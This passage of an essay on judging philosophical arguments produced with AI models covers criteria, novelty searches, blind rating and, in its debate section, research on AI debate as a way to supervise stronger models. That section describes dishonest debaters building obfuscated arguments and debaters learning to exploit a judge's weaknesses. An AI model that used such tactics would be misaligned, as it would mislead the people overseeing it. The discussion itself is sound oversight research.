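In philosophy, the equivalent of accuracy is usually agreement with people's judgments about cases, and those judgments may be what is in dispute. It is also controversial whether the other virtues should count there. Brenner (2023) discusses appeals to simplicity and elegance in metaphysics, and a dissertation, *Theoretical Virtues in Science and Metaphysics*, examines whether philosophers can justify such appeals. A good reason for doubt is that philosophers who prefer simple definitions get no feedback on that preference, whereas scientists can find out over time whether the simpler theories in their field tend to survive new tests. It is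 therefore safest to use simplicity only to choose between definitions that handle the cases equally well.

The table lists what to check for each criterion. The last column is an informed guess, because nobody has measured how easily models imitate each one.

| Criterion | What a reader checks | How easily fluent text imitates it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable premises | Each premise, including unstated ones | Easily, if the reader doesn't know the subject |
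| Sufficient premises | Whether the conclusion could be false although the premises are true | Easily in flowing prose, less easily in numbered steps |
| Effectiveness | Whether it persuades people | Very easily |
| Answers to objections | Whether an informed opponent would raise these objections | Easily, with weak objections |
| Accuracy | Fit with data, or with cases that someone else picked | With difficulty |
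| Consistency | Contradictions within the text and with accepted work | With difficulty in a short text, more easily in a long one |
| Scope | Whether the further results really follow | Easily, with a list of applications |
| Simplicity | The number of assumptions, exceptions and undefined terms | Fairly easily, because a vague term can hide an exception |
| Fruitfulness | What other people later do with it | Easily at first, since anyone can promise results |
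| Novelty | Whether earlier work contains the idea | Easily, with new terminology |

### Checking whether an idea is new

Expert readers are unreliable judges of novelty, as the falling novelty scores in the study by Si and colleagues suggest. A search for earlier work is better evidence. It could go like this:

1. State the idea in one plain sentence, without any terms the author or the model invented.
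2. List other words for its main concepts, including those that neighbouring fields use.
3. Search for each, ask a model for candidates, and open every source it names.
4. Follow the references in the closest match, and look up who has cited it since.
5. Record where and when the search took place, so that others can extend it.

A failed search lowers the chance that somebody has already published the idea, but often not by much. Suppose the chance was 60 per cent beforehand, and that a search of this kind finds an existing source four times out of five. After finding nothing, the chance is still

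(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4) = 23 per cent.

Searching by position instead of by keyword could help. Noichl's 2024 essay *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* describes a pilot in which GPT-4o read 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI, extracted 6,059 distinct positions, and recorded whether each paper argued for or against them. On the resulting map, defenders and critics of the same argument often appeared close together. A person with a new objection could look up the position it attacks and see who has already argued against it. But the pilot covered only one field, and Noichl doesn't report how often the model misread a paper, so an idea's absence from such a map would be weaker evidence about whether it is new than its presence would be.

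### Procedures for people

Researchers have tested blind rating directly on conceptual arguments. The other procedures described here for people to use are proposals, and the evidence for them is indirect.

To rate texts blind, someone first removes every sign of who or what wrote them. Each rater then scores them alone, and the group discusses only the large disagreements. Anyone who changes a score records the reason, and the original score stays on file. Cooper and colleagues followed most of this procedure in their rating test. Even before the discussion, the raters ordered critiques of the same position much as the group's final average did. Their ranking losses were between 0.007 and 0.024, against 0.068 for GPT-5, though the sample is too small for a firm comparison with GPT-5. The result suggests that discussion is more useful for settling how good an argument is than which of two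 is better.

Raters often recognize a model's prose, so removing names doesn't fully blind them. Si and colleagues had a model rewrite every text in the same style, which hides the author better but may change what a text claims.

In a second procedure, a reader who hasn't seen the conversation with the model reconstructs the argument from the text alone. They write down the conclusion and the premises, and mark every premise they had to supply. The author compares this reconstruction with what they meant. Another reader can then rate the reconstruction without seeing the prose, which removes much of the advantage of fluent writing.

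Cooper and colleagues' raters disagreed about how much credit to give some model-written critiques that made a correct point, apparently by accident, and followed it with a sentence that showed no understanding of it. Their disagreement is a good reason to try marking the premises a reader supplies. A generous reader can easily repair an argument like that without noticing, and the marks make the repair visible.

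The author can also defend the claim without the model's help. A colleague picks a case that isn't in the paper, and the author explains what the claim implies about it and why. The author then states the best objection to the claim and what would make them give it up. This tests the author's understanding, which answerability requires, but it is a poor test of truth because a confident speaker can defend a false claim well.

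Finally, the author can ask a model to argue both sides. In two new conversations, they present the claim without saying who holds it, and ask for the best case for it in one and the best case against it in the other, at the same length. They then list the premises on which the two cases disagree and judge those one by one.

It would be a mistake to judge each case by the overall impression it makes, because a case may seem stronger due to what the model already believed or which case the reader saw last. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports experiments with subjective questions in which models were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs. Yet when judges compared arguments in pairs, they rated those that went against the model's beliefs higher for quality, especially clarity and relevance. When two models took turns, the second to speak had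 an advantage.

### Debate between models

In a debate, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors. They hoped each debater would point out the flaws in the other's case until the judge had only a small, simple question to settle.

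*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the results since then as mixed. Debate has worked best when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In that setting, Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly. Conceptual questions are closer to the second case, because the debaters have no hidden text that contains the answer.

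Carro and colleagues tested debate with non-experts. Each judge chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single model argued for one of the statements, accuracy hardly changed (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after). The model argued for the false statement in about half of these sessions.

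The improvement was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), but it is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic. Random guessing would have been right half the time, which is already better than the judges' initial 41.3 per cent. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, 53 of whom were right at the end. If so, their final accuracy isn't clearly better than chance.

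Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but that difference could easily be chance (*p* = 1.0). Groups of people did better when they combined their answers in a weighted vote (45.8 per cent before and 65.3 after). Letting judges talk to each other was riskier. In panels of similar judges, minorities that were initially right gave in more often than those that were initially wrong. In more diverse panels, the initially wrong minorities gave in more often.

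Model judges gained less from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, although that fall may be due to chance. A weaker model may therefore not be an adequate substitute for a human judge.

#### Arguments that nobody can refute in time

Debate also has a theoretical weakness, the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument with so many parts that an equally capable honest opponent can't find the flaw in a reasonable time. The opponent may be sure that something is wrong but unable to say what. Cooper and colleagues think this problem may be worse in philosophy than elsewhere, and included clarity in their rubric partly because of it.

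Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, propose a rule against such arguments. The debater who defends a claim has to break it into smaller claims. The opponent can dispute one of these or win by showing that the whole case is too sensitive to small errors.

Their example is a claim that counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If the defender says that 66 do but the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the defender is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who checks ten of the 66 at random has at least a 96 per cent chance of finding a mistake. If the defender instead says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake would be enough to overturn it, and ten random checks might have only a 20 per cent chance of finding that mistake. The proposed rule doesn't let the defender rely on such a narrow majority.

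When the smaller claims need breaking up too, the opponent repeats the choice at each level. If the opponent has at least a one in four chance of picking a false claim at every level, the chance of following the error through three levels is at least 1 in 64. About 190 runs would give a 95 per cent chance of finding it, whereas an exhaustive check would cover nearly a million claims if each claim were split into 99 smaller ones. Li, Xun and colleagues prove that honest and correct play is the best strategy for both debaters. The proof assumes that a case can be divided into claims that aren't too sensitive to error, and that people can judge the smallest claims. Nobody has yet shown that the protocol works with real models.

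A case that depends on fuzzy judgments should not collapse when one of them is wrong, and this rule is useful even when no debate is held. But many philosophical arguments fail this test. An argument that needs all seven of its premises fails if one is false, and a single counterexample refutes a definition. A strict version of the rule would therefore reject nearly every definition of lying. The rule suits questions where many separate pieces of evidence add up, such as whether most people use "lie" in a certain way. For definitions and short proofs, the reader still has to check everything.

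Debate may also become less reliable as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of supervision game in which debate succeeded most often, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised model grew stronger. Debaters can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Most of these experiments used questions with known answers, so they can't show how reliable a judge's verdict is when there is no known answer.

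### Whether anyone can recognize good philosophy

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that the criteria measure anything. A model may learn good philosophical reasoning in pretraining and then lose it in posttraining, which rewards arguments that look good to users. People might not notice, because they often fail to recognize good philosophy. A user would also have to choose which philosophers the model should imitate, which requires the judgment the user hoped to get from the model.

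A second worry is that philosophers disagree about what good philosophy is. Asked how we can know that something is true, one model might answer in terms of evidence and logic, while another might write about the instability of language, in the manner of Jacques Derrida. Admirers of each answer might deny that the other is philosophy. Criteria such as cogency and simplicity favour the first kind of answer, so they can't settle the dispute neutrally.

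Partial standards are enough to reject bad work. Noichl's essay won a prize in a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy whose judges had no agreed definition of either. They still found it easier to agree on the four best of the 90 entries than on how to rank those four. They could also point to specific faults. One judge showed that a paper used "deduction" to mean both reasoning from the general to the particular and reasoning whose premises guarantee its conclusion. A reader can recognize this mistake without a theory of good philosophy.

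But the competition also shows the limits of partial standards. One of its judges criticized an entry for stating many claims without arguing for them, but still supported giving it a top prize because its ideas were so thought-provoking. Faults can justify rejecting a text, but a text without faults isn't necessarily valuable. A model that learns to avoid every fault on a list may produce dull essays that nobody can object to, or essays whose mistakes go unnoticed because the list doesn't cover them.

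Another reply is that people can transfer habits from subjects where they can check their conclusions against reality. Someone who has learned from failed predictions to distrust explanations that fit any outcome can apply the same distrust in philosophy. This probably helps, but philosophy may also require kinds of reasoning that people have not been able to improve through experiments, and nobody knows how far the habits carry over.

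I think the sceptics are right that no current procedure can certify a piece of philosophy as good. This is a strong reason to make a model show its reasoning step by step instead of trusting its verdicts, since a reader can at least reject a bad step. But the lack of such a procedure doesn't justify treating all arguments as equally good, and even the sceptics rely on readers to judge whether their conclusion follows.

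### The definition of lying

Under Definition 2, lying is asserting something one believes to be false. The table applies the criteria to this definition. Because the example is invented, the rows on procedures describe what each procedure would probably reveal.

| Test | Result | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | The student refutes the traditional definition if he is lying | Whether he is lying |
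| Answers to objections | No reply yet to those who call his denial a formality | Whether a good reply exists |
| Accuracy | Right about the prisoner and Mary | The student and the actor, until "assert" has a definition |
| Consistency | No contradiction | Whether it fits a good theory of assertion |
| Scope and depth | Covers lies that nobody believes | What it implies about the servant's "Madam is not at home" |
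| Simplicity | Shorter than Definition 1, but with a vague term | How long it will be once "assert" has a definition |
| Fruitfulness | It led to a question about assertion | Whether the answer explains anything besides lying |
| Novelty | Fails, because Sorensen published nearly the same definition in 2007 | Whether a new account of "assert" would be original |
| Blind rating | Would show how many readers accept the student case | Whether those readers are right |
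| Reconstruction | A fresh reader would have to supply a meaning for "assert" | Which meaning the author intended |
| Defence without the model | The author would have to say whether the servant lies, and why | Whether the author's reason also fits the student |
| Arguing the opposite, or debate | The other side could simply deny that the student lies | Nearly everything, since the judge's own intuition would decide |

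Definition 2 is worth keeping as a working definition, but the author shouldn't publish it as finished or as new. The next step is to define "assert" without mentioning stages or deans, and then to test the revised definition on cases someone else has picked.

Even if careful readers still disagree about the student, the author can defend the more modest claim that if the student is lying and doesn't intend to deceive anyone, then lying doesn't require an intent to deceive. Anyone can check that this follows, and people on both sides can accept it. But the claim isn't new, and it leaves open the question the author wanted to answer.
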